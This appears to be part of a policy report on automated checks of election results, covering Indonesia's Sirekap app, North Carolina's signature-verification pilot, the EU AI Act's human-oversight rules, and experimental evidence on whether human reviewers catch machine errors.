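JagaSuara described the errors as random, with all three pairs gaining votes. More errors removed votes than added them, but the average addition was 123 votes and the average loss was only 32. The examples of 884 and 817 suggest that random misreading tends to inflate small totals. When the software reads an extra 8 in front of a 17, it adds 800 votes, but misreading a 17 can't remove more than 17.

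This also helps to explain why Prabowo, who won the election, gained least. A popular candidate has more votes to lose when the software drops or misreads a digit. The errors on the website unintentionally made his lead look smaller than it was, so they are weak evidence of fraud in his favour. His opponents alleged such fraud in court on several other grounds as well.

#### After the election

The commission blamed the handwriting software and denied that it had inflated anyone's votes. Republika (2024) reported in March that the commission had corrected errors against the paper sheets, including errors that members of the public had found. The website showed the images as well as the figures, which let people find those errors and made it much easier to prove them.

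JagaSuara also criticised the later stages of checking, finding that polling staff could not correct some pages and that verification at the next level worked badly. When the KPU declared the result, Sirekap had data from only 78.8 per cent of stations, compared with 92.2 per cent for the older, typed system in 2019, even though automatic reading was supposed to be faster. JagaSuara called for an audit of the commission's spending on the app, which would not be an audit of the tool itself.

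Kisworo recommended to the court that the KPU verify figures before publishing them. The KPU used Sirekap again in the regional elections later in 2024. Before those elections, commissioner Betty Epsilon Idroos said the KPU would present its plans for the app to a parliamentary committee, according to Djawanews. A petitioner has since challenged three of the KPU's decisions, including its technical instructions for Sirekap, at the Constitutional Court of Indonesia.

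The next national election is in 2029, and the commission expects preparations to begin in June 2027. RRI's *KPU Seeks Regulatory Certainty as 2029 Election Preparations Begin* (2026) reports that preparations will proceed under the 2017 election law until parliament passes a revised one. The commission can adopt Kisworo's proposal without waiting for parliament, because it issues its own regulations on counting and collation.

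### North Carolina's signature pilot

North Carolina's pilot checked the signatures on postal ballots, so it provides only indirect evidence about automated checks on results. But its figures show how many of the software's flags people rejected, which the figures from Albania and Indonesia do not.

A 2023 state law required ten counties to test signature software on ballots from the 2024 primary. Brinson Bell (2024), executive director of the State Board of Elections, set out the procedure in *Numbered Memo 2024-04*. The software compared the signature on each envelope with one on file. County boards had to accept every match without further review. If the software found no match, board members compared the signatures themselves at an open meeting and voted. The pilot did not affect whether a ballot counted.

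Board members had to start by presuming that a signature was the voter's, and look for innocent explanations for any differences, such as age, illness or an uneven writing surface. They could reject it only if they found beyond a reasonable doubt that it differed in several obvious and significant ways from every signature on file.

Carolina Public Press reported that, according to the state board's final report, the software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, or about 11 per cent. Only six still failed after manual review. By the reviewers' standard, 233 of the 239 flags, or 97.5 per cent, were false alarms. At the same rates, 100,000 postal ballots would produce about 10,700 flags, of which reviewers would uphold about 270.

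The software may have been more likely to wrongly flag older voters' signatures. In Rowan County, it flagged 24 of 308 signatures, and staff accepted all but one of them. Voters whose ballots needed the extra review were 67 years old on average. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said that the signatures still resembled those on file but were "just shakier or more sideways". The software also had trouble comparing ink signatures with digital ones. It probably had to do this often, because most signatures on North Carolina's voter registration forms come from motor vehicle offices, where people sign on an electronic pad.

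The 97.5 per cent figure needs some caution, because the standard for rejection was so high that the boards may have accepted a few signatures that someone else had written. The pilot also did not measure missed errors, because nobody reviewed the 1,996 signatures that the software matched. If 20 of those had been forgeries, the results would look the same. Board members could have checked a random sample of 200 matches for less work than the 239 flags required, or the state could have mixed in test signatures that it knew to be false.

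International IDEA cites signature matching as an example of AI that is generally more predictable than a chatbot. That is probably true, since the software can only give a score and cannot invent an answer. But it can still create a lot of unnecessary work if it flags one genuine signature in ten.

The project also ran late. In April 2024 a state official said finding suitable software had been harder than expected, according to WFAE's *Signature verification pilot behind schedule in North Carolina* (2024). The scanners arrived in June, months after the primary, and had trouble reading the barcodes on the envelopes. The pilot cost over $450,000, mostly for equipment, plus about $8,000 for the counties. This works out at around $205 per signature, though the counties could reuse the machines. Staff time ranged from an hour or two in small counties to 80 hours in Durham.

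Some counties had no trouble. Bertie's elections director said that only one ballot had needed a second look and welcomed the early practice. But Jay DeLancy, an activist who had recommended signature verification to lawmakers in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results. Brinson Bell asked for at least six months to find a better vendor if the legislature extended the programme statewide. A new law had also shortened the time for counting postal ballots, so reviewers would have to deal with the flags on election day, which Main said already lasted 15 or 16 hours.

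### The four cases compared

| Place | What the software did | What people did | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, 2025 | Counted ballots that staff held up to it | Counted the same ballots by hand and supervised the scanning | The software counted some votes twice and missed some valid ones | The commission is planning staff training and considering further uses for 2027 |
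| Australia, Senate elections | Read the preferences on ballot papers | Entered the preferences too | A tool audit found a small share of mismatches | The scanning procedure stayed the same; the commission is writing an AI strategy |
| Indonesia, 2024 | Read handwritten result sheets and supplied figures for a public website | Flagged errors at polling stations and corrected them at regional offices after publication | The website showed wrong totals, and the commission corrected figures for 154,541 stations | The commission used the app again in regional elections; preparations for 2029 will begin under the existing law |
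| North Carolina, 2024 | Compared signatures on postal ballots with those on file | Reviewed only the signatures that the software did not match | People accepted 233 of the 239 flagged signatures | The state board asked for at least six months to find a better vendor before any expansion |

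## What do the rules on human oversight require?

Most rules on human oversight of AI are far more general than the instructions that the North Carolina reviewers in the previous section had for judging signatures. Some are binding law, which a regulator or court can enforce. Others are policies that an electoral commission has written for itself, or advice from international organisations, and a commission that ignores these may face only criticism.

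### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules. They apply to providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them. An electoral commission in an EU country would usually be a deployer. The Act also binds providers based outside the EU if they sell a system in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It doesn't bind Nigeria's electoral commission, though the commission could write the same requirements into a contract with a supplier.

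The rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, most of which the Act lists by purpose in Annex III. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

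Article 14 sets out what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which a provider must enable that person, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
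- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

If these rules applied to software that reads result sheets, a reviewer would need to know its typical mistakes, such as confusing 1 with 7, and see the photograph as well as the software's reading. The reviewer would also need the power to release a correct sheet that the software had held back. A hard block on misread handwriting would be difficult to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody could override it. A block on results with more votes than accredited voters would be easier to defend as "proportionate" where the law already requires officials to cancel such results.

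The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A provider could perhaps meet it with a paragraph in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines how hard the requirement is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the electoral commission, rather than the software company, can control how many sheets an official has to review late at night.

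Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Under a separate duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of general AI literacy among their staff until July, but now they only have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

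The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 12 also requires the system's log to identify those people. A similar rule for result sheets would stop a presiding officer from overriding a flag on their own. But for other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or require the log to name them.

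#### Records, complaints and fines

All high-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an election dispute that goes through several courts, though a commission could keep the logs longer. A log of the software's actions also might not show why an official dismissed a flag.

Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must include how they will carry out human oversight. Article 49 requires them to register their use of these systems in an EU database. These duties would give observers information to review before an election.

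Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a supplier might be fined for its part in a failure even if the electoral commission is not.

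The Act does not require election systems to be audited. Even if a system is high-risk, its provider checks it against the requirements without involving an outside body.

### Does the Act cover a check on results?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The election entry in Annex III covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The entry is meant to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference", according to the European Commission's *Recital 62*.

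The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) turn this into two conditions. The system's intended purpose must be to influence the outcome or voting behaviour, and people must be directly exposed to its output.

A check on results would probably not meet the condition about purpose. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and a provider of result-checking software will describe the software as a way to find errors. Under the draft guidelines, a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". The European Commission also lists automatic ballot counting as an example that falls outside the entry, if the software only recognises and tallies ballots. Reading the figures on a result sheet and adding them up is very similar to counting ballots in this way.

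The examples do not include software that flags suspicious results. One argument for covering it is that it goes beyond mechanical recognition by picking out some results as less trustworthy than others. The rules for courts make a comparable distinction. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, software that transcribes hearings is not high-risk, even though its mistakes could affect people's rights. It could be high-risk if it then selected the key arguments for a judge. But the entry on courts covers AI that helps judges to research facts, whereas the entry on elections covers AI meant to influence elections, so a tool that evaluates results would still need that purpose to be covered.

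A better argument starts from the word "outcome". The European Commission writes in the draft that influencing an outcome can involve stages other than voting, such as the redrawing of constituency boundaries. New boundaries can change who wins even if every voter makes the same choice as before, and so can holding back result sheets. But the Commission also describes the necessary intention as an effect on voters' choice or turnout, which fits neither redrawing boundaries nor holding back result sheets. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the Commission should settle in the final version which one prevails.

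Even on the wider reading, a supplier could argue that its tool, like vote counting, is meant to establish the outcome accurately. I think that is the stronger position.

The condition about exposure is less important but easy to misread. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) lists ballot counting among the tools whose output people are not directly exposed to, but the European Commission's stated reason for excluding ballot counting is its purpose. The difference would matter for a system like Indonesia's Sirekap, whose figures anyone could see on a website. Publishing the figures could remove an exclusion based on exposure, but this one depends on purpose, so publication makes no difference.

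The European Partnership for Democracy wants the entry to cover more, including voter analysis that feeds directly into campaigns. But it recommends leaving out software that verifies voter lists, because its function is administrative, even though errors could affect who takes part. The same reasoning would exclude software that checks result sheets.

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a reviewer. Removing the reviewer from a result check wouldn't make it high-risk either, so the Act would treat a check that blocks a result outright the same way as one that raises a flag officials can ignore.

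Even if a result check fell within the entry, its provider could try to claim an exemption. Article 6(3) exempts systems that improve the result of a completed human activity or perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, which is roughly what digit-reading software does. But the draft guidelines would treat a product's digit reader, anomaly detector and blocking mechanism as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so the provider could not claim a separate exemption for each.

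Simple arithmetic rules would probably fall outside the Act. The European Commission says in the draft that even a voting advice questionnaire with fixed scoring would not qualify as an AI system.

An electoral commission in the EU could therefore probably use automated checks on results without meeting Article 14. The European Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, and courts will ultimately decide what the Act means.

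### Other binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, which must implement it through their own laws or other measures. It applies to public authorities' use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no list of purposes like Annex III, so a check on election results fits within its scope more easily.

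The convention's requirements are much less specific. Article 5 requires states to seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks. If a system could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that it is documented and that the people concerned can complain to a competent authority. The convention does not specify what a reviewer must be able to do. States report to each other on their progress, and no special court hears cases under the convention. Nigeria did not take part in the negotiations.

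Nigeria has a binding rule on automated decisions. Section 37 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, consent, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. The organisation responsible must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The data protection regulator can issue orders and impose penalties, and people can sue for damages.

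This rule is more useful for the voter register than for result sheets. If software removed someone from the register without any human decision, that person would have a strong case. A result sheet mostly contains totals for a polling unit, so it is hard to show that blocking one is a decision about any particular voter. A candidate might argue that the votes cast for them are their personal data and that losing those votes has a significant effect, but a court might well regard the result as a fact about the election.

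The word "solely" is another obstacle. If the presiding officer can override a flag, a person takes part in the decision, and the commission can argue that section 37 does not apply. A block that nobody can lift fits the section better, though the commission could still point to the paper sheet that goes to collation.

### Commissions' own policies

Australian government policy requires federal agencies, including the Australian Electoral Commission, to publish a statement about their use of AI, update it at least once a year and name an accountable official. The commission's August 2025 statement lists coding software, a planned trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and aids such as speech-to-text. The commission tells staff not to rely on AI-generated content without human review and not to use AI in dealings with the public. Staff must complete training before they use Copilot, and the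 commission uses internal audits to check for breaches of the rules.

The statement omits the software that reads Senate ballot papers. Its rules on human review cover uses such as a chatbot's summary of a meeting, while the separate Senate procedure governs the machine reading of votes.

The Victorian Electoral Commission promises in its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* that AI is "never used to run elections in Victoria or determine results". The Electoral Commissioner is accountable for the use of AI elsewhere in the organisation. The commission also promises to assess each tool for accuracy and fairness before using it, review tools regularly for bias, train staff, and always involve people.

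An outsider can test the ban more easily than any of the other promises, because finding one AI tool in the count would prove a breach. It is much harder to prove that people were not involved "responsibly", because the statement doesn't define responsible involvement.

Nigeria's five principles include human oversight but do not define it. The commission's 2025 technology policy is more specific about testing and publication. But a commission is usually responsible for enforcing its own policy, and it may have little reason to announce a breach. Neither Australian statement sets out a remedy for a candidate or voter if staff ignore it.

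### International and American guidance

International IDEA's guidance deals most closely with result sheets. Juneja recommends that commissions run automated and human-led versions of a process in parallel during a pilot, then compare the outcomes. Albania took much the same approach when it ran its trial beside a manual count. Juneja also prefers models that officials can explain, continuous audits of performance, security and ethics, and some form of appeal, but doesn't specify who should carry out the audits or hear the appeals. The guidance is an introduction for commissions considering AI, and Juneja states that it isn't meant as a set of instructions.

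To reduce false alarms, he suggests that officials could investigate only the places where a model gives a probability of fraud above a set level, such as 90 per cent. This would reduce the workload, but there are so few reliable records of past fraud that nobody can easily check whether 90 per cent of such flags are correct. A commission that adopted this threshold would still need people to examine some of the results below it.

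According to International IDEA, participants at a workshop for electoral authorities suggested questions to ask suppliers, including how reliable a system is, what its limits are, and whether the service includes human oversight and validation. A commission should be careful with the last question, because a supplier that provides the reviewers may also decide which of its own software's flags to dismiss.

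In June 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *From Promise to Practice*, a guide for electoral authorities. In its summary of the guide, UNDP calls for broad political agreement on the use of AI, especially if a system affects people's rights or acts with a high degree of autonomy. The UN's political affairs department (UN DPPA) welcomed the guide, saying that "human oversight must remain essential". These aims are sensible, but an official needs a procedure for handling results that an AI check flags on election night.

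The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sends observers to elections through its human rights office, ODIHR. ODIHR's *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections* (2024) is mainly for those observers, although governments can use it too. It has sections on training polling officials, certifying technology, access to documents, resolving disputes and managing results. Governments face no penalty under the handbook for ignoring its advice, but observers can criticise them in a public report.

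Under the handbook's principle of universal verifiability, which goes further than a promise of oversight, a voting system should be able to show all voters that their votes were counted as cast, and an independent third party should be able to establish whether the result was reported honestly. The handbook applies this principle to technology for casting and counting votes, and treats results management as a separate, "ancillary" system. An automated check on result sheets fits better in the second group, so the principle probably doesn't cover it. That is unfortunate, because a false total can change an election just as a miscounted ballot can.

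In the United States, the Election Assistance Commission certifies voting equipment, though states decide whether to make certification compulsory. It also advises the state and local officials who run elections. Its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines require that a software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Its material on AI for election officials mostly covers false information and the use of chatbots. Neither the guidelines nor the AI material gives a procedure for reviewing flags on result sheets.

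### Seven points compared

The table compares eight texts on seven points that matter to someone reviewing a flag. A dash means the text has no specific requirement or advice on that point. The EU AI Act row shows what would apply if a result check were high-risk.

| Text | Who reviews | Power to override | Training | Time allowed | Logs | Appeal by parties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
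| EU AI Act | People with competence and authority | Yes, and to stop the system | Required | – | Automatic, kept for at least six months | Complaint to a regulator | No, providers assess election systems themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | – | – | Encouraged | – | General documentation | Complaint by people affected | – |
| Nigeria Data Protection Act, section 37 | A person, on request | Implied by the right to contest | – | – | – | Only for the individual concerned | – |
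| Nigeria's five principles | No one named | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Australian federal statement | Staff who use the tool | – | Required for Copilot | – | General records laws | – | Internal audits only |
| Victorian statement | No one named | – | Promised | – | – | – | Regular reviews, reviewer not named |
| Juneja | Staff with relevant expertise | – | Advised for chatbots | – | – | Advised in general terms | Audits advised, auditor not named |
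| OSCE/ODIHR | No section on it | No section on it | Topic for observers | No section on it | Notes that experts must inspect voting machine logs | Topic for observers | Certification is a topic for observers |

None of the eight texts sets a minimum time for a review. In the earlier worked example, software that read 99.5 per cent of digits correctly produced about 18,300 flags. If 100 reviewers shared these over a ten-hour day, each would have 183 sheets and a little over three minutes per sheet. With the less accurate software, which produced 64,500 flags, the same reviewers would have less than a minute per sheet. A commission could describe both arrangements as human oversight without contradicting anything in the table.

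Only the EU AI Act explicitly gives reviewers the power to override the AI. A reviewer without that power can notice a mistake but not correct it. None of the texts clearly requires a log of overrides and the reasons for them.

The complaints procedures are a poor substitute for an appeal by a party agent. A market surveillance authority can investigate a supplier, but it is unlikely to decide on election night whether a handwritten figure is 120 or 126.

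### General principles or specific duties

There is a good case for keeping international rules general. Fernández Gibaja points out that some electoral authorities are permanent while others operate only during election periods, and that some countries split the work of running elections and settling disputes between several bodies. A rule that two trained officials must approve every correction could work well in an Australian counting centre but might delay a valid result for hours at a remote Nigerian polling unit with no network.

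Detailed rules can also go out of date. A requirement to review every digit below a certain confidence score would suit software that reads one character at a time, but it might not fit a vision-language model that reads the whole page and gives no score for each digit. General principles are also easier for governments to agree on, which matters if they would otherwise agree on nothing.

A general principle of human oversight is difficult to enforce. Two commissions might each receive 500 flags. In the first, an official compares every flagged sheet with its photograph, records a reason for each decision and lets party agents object. In the second, an official selects all 500 and clicks "approve". Both can say that a person made the final decision, so even an observer who strongly preferred the first procedure could not show that the second broke a rule that only required human oversight.

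The disagreement is easier to resolve if each commission has to fill in the details itself. An international text could require each commission to publish its answers on the seven points before the election. One commission might promise two reviewers and five minutes per sheet, while another might promise one reviewer and a right for agents to object before collation. Observers could then compare the logs with what the commission promised, and the rules could still differ between countries.

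Commissions have a reason to resist this. A losing candidate could search the logs for sheets that were checked for four minutes instead of the required five, then ask a court to cancel the results. The rules could address this by stating that a procedural breach invalidates a result only if it could have affected the count. Without such a limit, a commission's lawyers would probably advise it to promise as little as possible.

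## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated checks?

Reviewers with enough time, good training and the power to override the software can still approve wrong result sheets. How many errors they catch depends on which sheets the software sends them and how well they judge those sheets.

Suppose software flags 90 per cent of the wrong sheets, and reviewers uphold 80 per cent of those flags, meaning that they agree the sheet is wrong. The share of errors caught is:

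0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

The other 28 per cent of wrong sheets get through. In the earlier worked example, about 1,770 of Nigeria's 176,846 sheets were wrong. Reviewers would catch about 1,270 of these and wrongly dismiss the flags on about 320. The software would not flag the remaining 180, so reviewers would never see them. Perfect reviewers would raise the share of wrong sheets caught from 72 per cent to at most 90 per cent.

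Reviewing flags is mainly useful for removing false alarms. The software in that example also flagged 16,700 correct sheets, which reviewers would have to release. If they wrongly upheld only 2 per cent of these flags, they would hold back or "correct" about 330 sheets that had no errors.

The calculation changes if people read every sheet without seeing the software's output. If they find 80 per cent of the errors, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, an error gets through only when both miss it:

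0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Together they would find 98 per cent. That figure is optimistic, because a smudged digit is hard for both to read and someone still has to settle each disagreement correctly. This approach also means reading all 176,846 sheets instead of about 18,300. Checking the flagged sheets and a random sample of the others would take less work. A 5 per cent sample would contain about 7,900 unflagged sheets, of which about nine would be wrong. Finding those nine would hardly change the result, but it would give the commission a rough idea of how many errors the software misses.

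The 80 per cent is an assumption. The best evidence on how well people find a machine's mistakes comes from experiments on other tasks.

### Do people improve on the software?

The largest body of evidence concerns people who work with AI on all kinds of tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI outperforms about 70 per cent of people without it.

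Adding AI helped people on average. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI by itself, and in these the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain undetected mistakes. But its main finding matches that of an earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the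 AI's output, as in the review of flags.

The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, human involvement made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
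|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice as well as bad because they can't tell the difference.

Checking result sheets involves both kinds of task. Software is better at addition, so a reviewer who overrules it on a sum will usually be wrong. A person may well be better at reading an unclear digit, especially at the polling station, where the officer who wrote it can explain it. It would make sense for software to do the sums and people to decide what unclear digits say. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies with divided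 work may have differed in other ways too.

#### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop checking when the machine flags nothing. For example, a reviewer of result sheets might uphold a false alarm even though the photograph is clear. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer with this tendency dismisses correct flags.

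The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both in the summer of 2023. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

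The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The European Commission's policy unit, EU Policy Lab (2025), concluded in a January summary that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

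But the participants often did not follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The participants overruled the discriminatory AI about as often as the fair one, but this did not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because a small influence in the wrong direction is enough to change who gets hired.

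This is good evidence, with random assignment, experienced staff and real money. Its main weakness as a guide to elections is that nobody can look up the right answer to a hiring decision, whereas a reviewer of a result sheet can check the paper.

People may also accept advice that suits them. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies of this, including one by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices, but no more with AI than without it. An election official who expects fraud in one party's strongholds might uphold flags there and dismiss similar ones elsewhere. A commission could check for this by comparing how often each reviewer upholds flags in different areas.

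In other studies, too, people were poor at rejecting bad advice. Participants in an online experiment by Biermann and co-authors could not identify and improve a program's wrong recommendations, according to a policy brief by Walter (2023). An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, describes an experiment, possibly the same one, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the program worked. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices followed biased suggestions in a University of Washington hiring experiment, where researchers simulated the AI so they could control how biased it was.

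Green's review of oversight policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), is even more pessimistic. It concludes that the "vast majority of research" suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. It also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because officials feel safe adopting a flawed system and its supplier escapes some of the blame. The second argument fits elections well, because a commission that has promised "mandatory human oversight" may feel less need to publish its software's error rates, although these determine how many errors the reviewers have to catch.

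Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine article also mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected a program's wrong advice. Such experts have a lot of information about their cases that the program lacks, which may be why they succeeded. A reviewer who sees only the software's reading of a sheet does not have this advantage.

### Do voters notice altered printouts?

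The closest test of people checking a machine's output in an election involves ballot-marking devices. These touch-screen machines, common in parts of the United States, print a paper ballot from the choices a voter makes on the screen. A hacked machine could display the right choices but print different ones, and only the voter could notice.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They invited 241 people to try a new type of voting machine, without mentioning security. The ballot had 13 real contests from the previous year's election. The researchers altered one choice on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and poll workers recorded who reported a problem.

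| What the researchers did to help | Voters | Looked at the printout | Reported the error to a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Put a sign above the ballot scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminded voters to check, before they voted | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Told voters, after printing, that the paper was the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked voters, after printing, if they had carefully reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
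| Gave voters a list of candidates to choose and told them that the paper was the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Gave voters a list and asked if they had carefully reviewed each choice | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Without help, about one voter in 15 reported the error. The sign made no difference, and 11 of the 30 voters in that group didn't notice it. When voters were told that the paper was the official record, almost all of them looked at it, but only 16 per cent reported the error.

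The written list, together with the right question, made by far the biggest difference, probably because voters could check the printout against something other than their memory. The group had only 21 people, so the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 95 per cent. Even 65 per cent is far above the 7 per cent who reported the error without help.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated whether voters look at their printed ballots from whether they can find an error. They gave all 108 participants a list of candidates and altered the printouts. Only 25 people looked, and 19 of them, or 17.6 per cent of all participants, found at least one change. Reminders raised the share who looked from 2 to 44 per cent. People were more likely to look at a ballot with five contests than at one with 40.

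The 76 per cent success rate among those who looked is much higher than in Ann Arbor, where most voters who looked without help reported nothing. The list probably explains much of the difference. Some of Kortum's printouts also had changes to 40 per cent of the contests, which are easier to notice than a single change. And people who chose to look may have been more careful than the rest.

In a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people in advance to look for any differences between the printed ballot and their votes. They could use their list throughout. Across 1,440 contests, they missed three changes and wrongly marked one correct entry. The published accuracy of 99.8 per cent includes the many contests that the researchers had not altered. If the experimental groups were of equal size, as the total of 1,440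 suggests, there were 224 altered contests and people still found 221 of them, or 98.7 per cent.

These experiments suggest that people can find errors when checking is their task, they know that errors are possible, they have a reliable record to compare with and they take their time. An official who sees a flag and a button marked "approve" may have been warned of a possible error but lack the other three conditions. Voters in real elections also seem to check poorly. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their printouts. The others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest, compared with almost six seconds per contest on the long ballots in Kortum's 2022 experiment.

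### Why reviewers miss errors

**Errors are rare.** In the worked example, the software reads 99.5 per cent of digits correctly, but only about 9 per cent of its flags point to real errors. A reviewer who dismisses every flag without looking is right about 91 per cent of the time but catches no errors. After twenty false alarms in a row, an honest reviewer may start doing the same. North Carolina's reviewers, who accepted almost every flagged signature, had a similar run of false alarms.

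Checking unflagged sheets turns up even fewer errors. In the example, only about one in 900 is wrong, so an official could check them all day and find nothing. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that better AI gives people more reason to stop paying attention, and that the best joint performance may require a worse AI. Buying worse software for an election would be hard to defend, but the argument is a good reason to test the reviewers again whenever the software improves, since they may start to miss more errors even if the software misses fewer.

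**Fatigue can cause errors.** Albania's poll workers hurried at the end of a long day and caused double counting. The experiments reveal little about the size of this effect because participants judged only 12 pairs of applicants or checked one ballot, which takes minutes. Sierra Leone's tally centres work around the clock with three shifts of staff, but a polling station usually has only one shift.

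**Checking takes time.** In Ann Arbor, voters who noticed the change took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting the ballot, while those who didn't took 43. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, since people who find an error stop to think about it. In Kortum's 2022 experiment, people needed 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40, or about 6 to 11 seconds per contest. At those speeds, comparing the seven or so figures on a short result sheet would take 40 to 80 seconds. The reviewer must also check the sums and record a decision, and handwriting is harder to read than print.

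A little over three minutes, as in the previous section's first example, would probably be enough time for a reviewer to check a sheet, but less than a minute, as with the less accurate software, would be too short.

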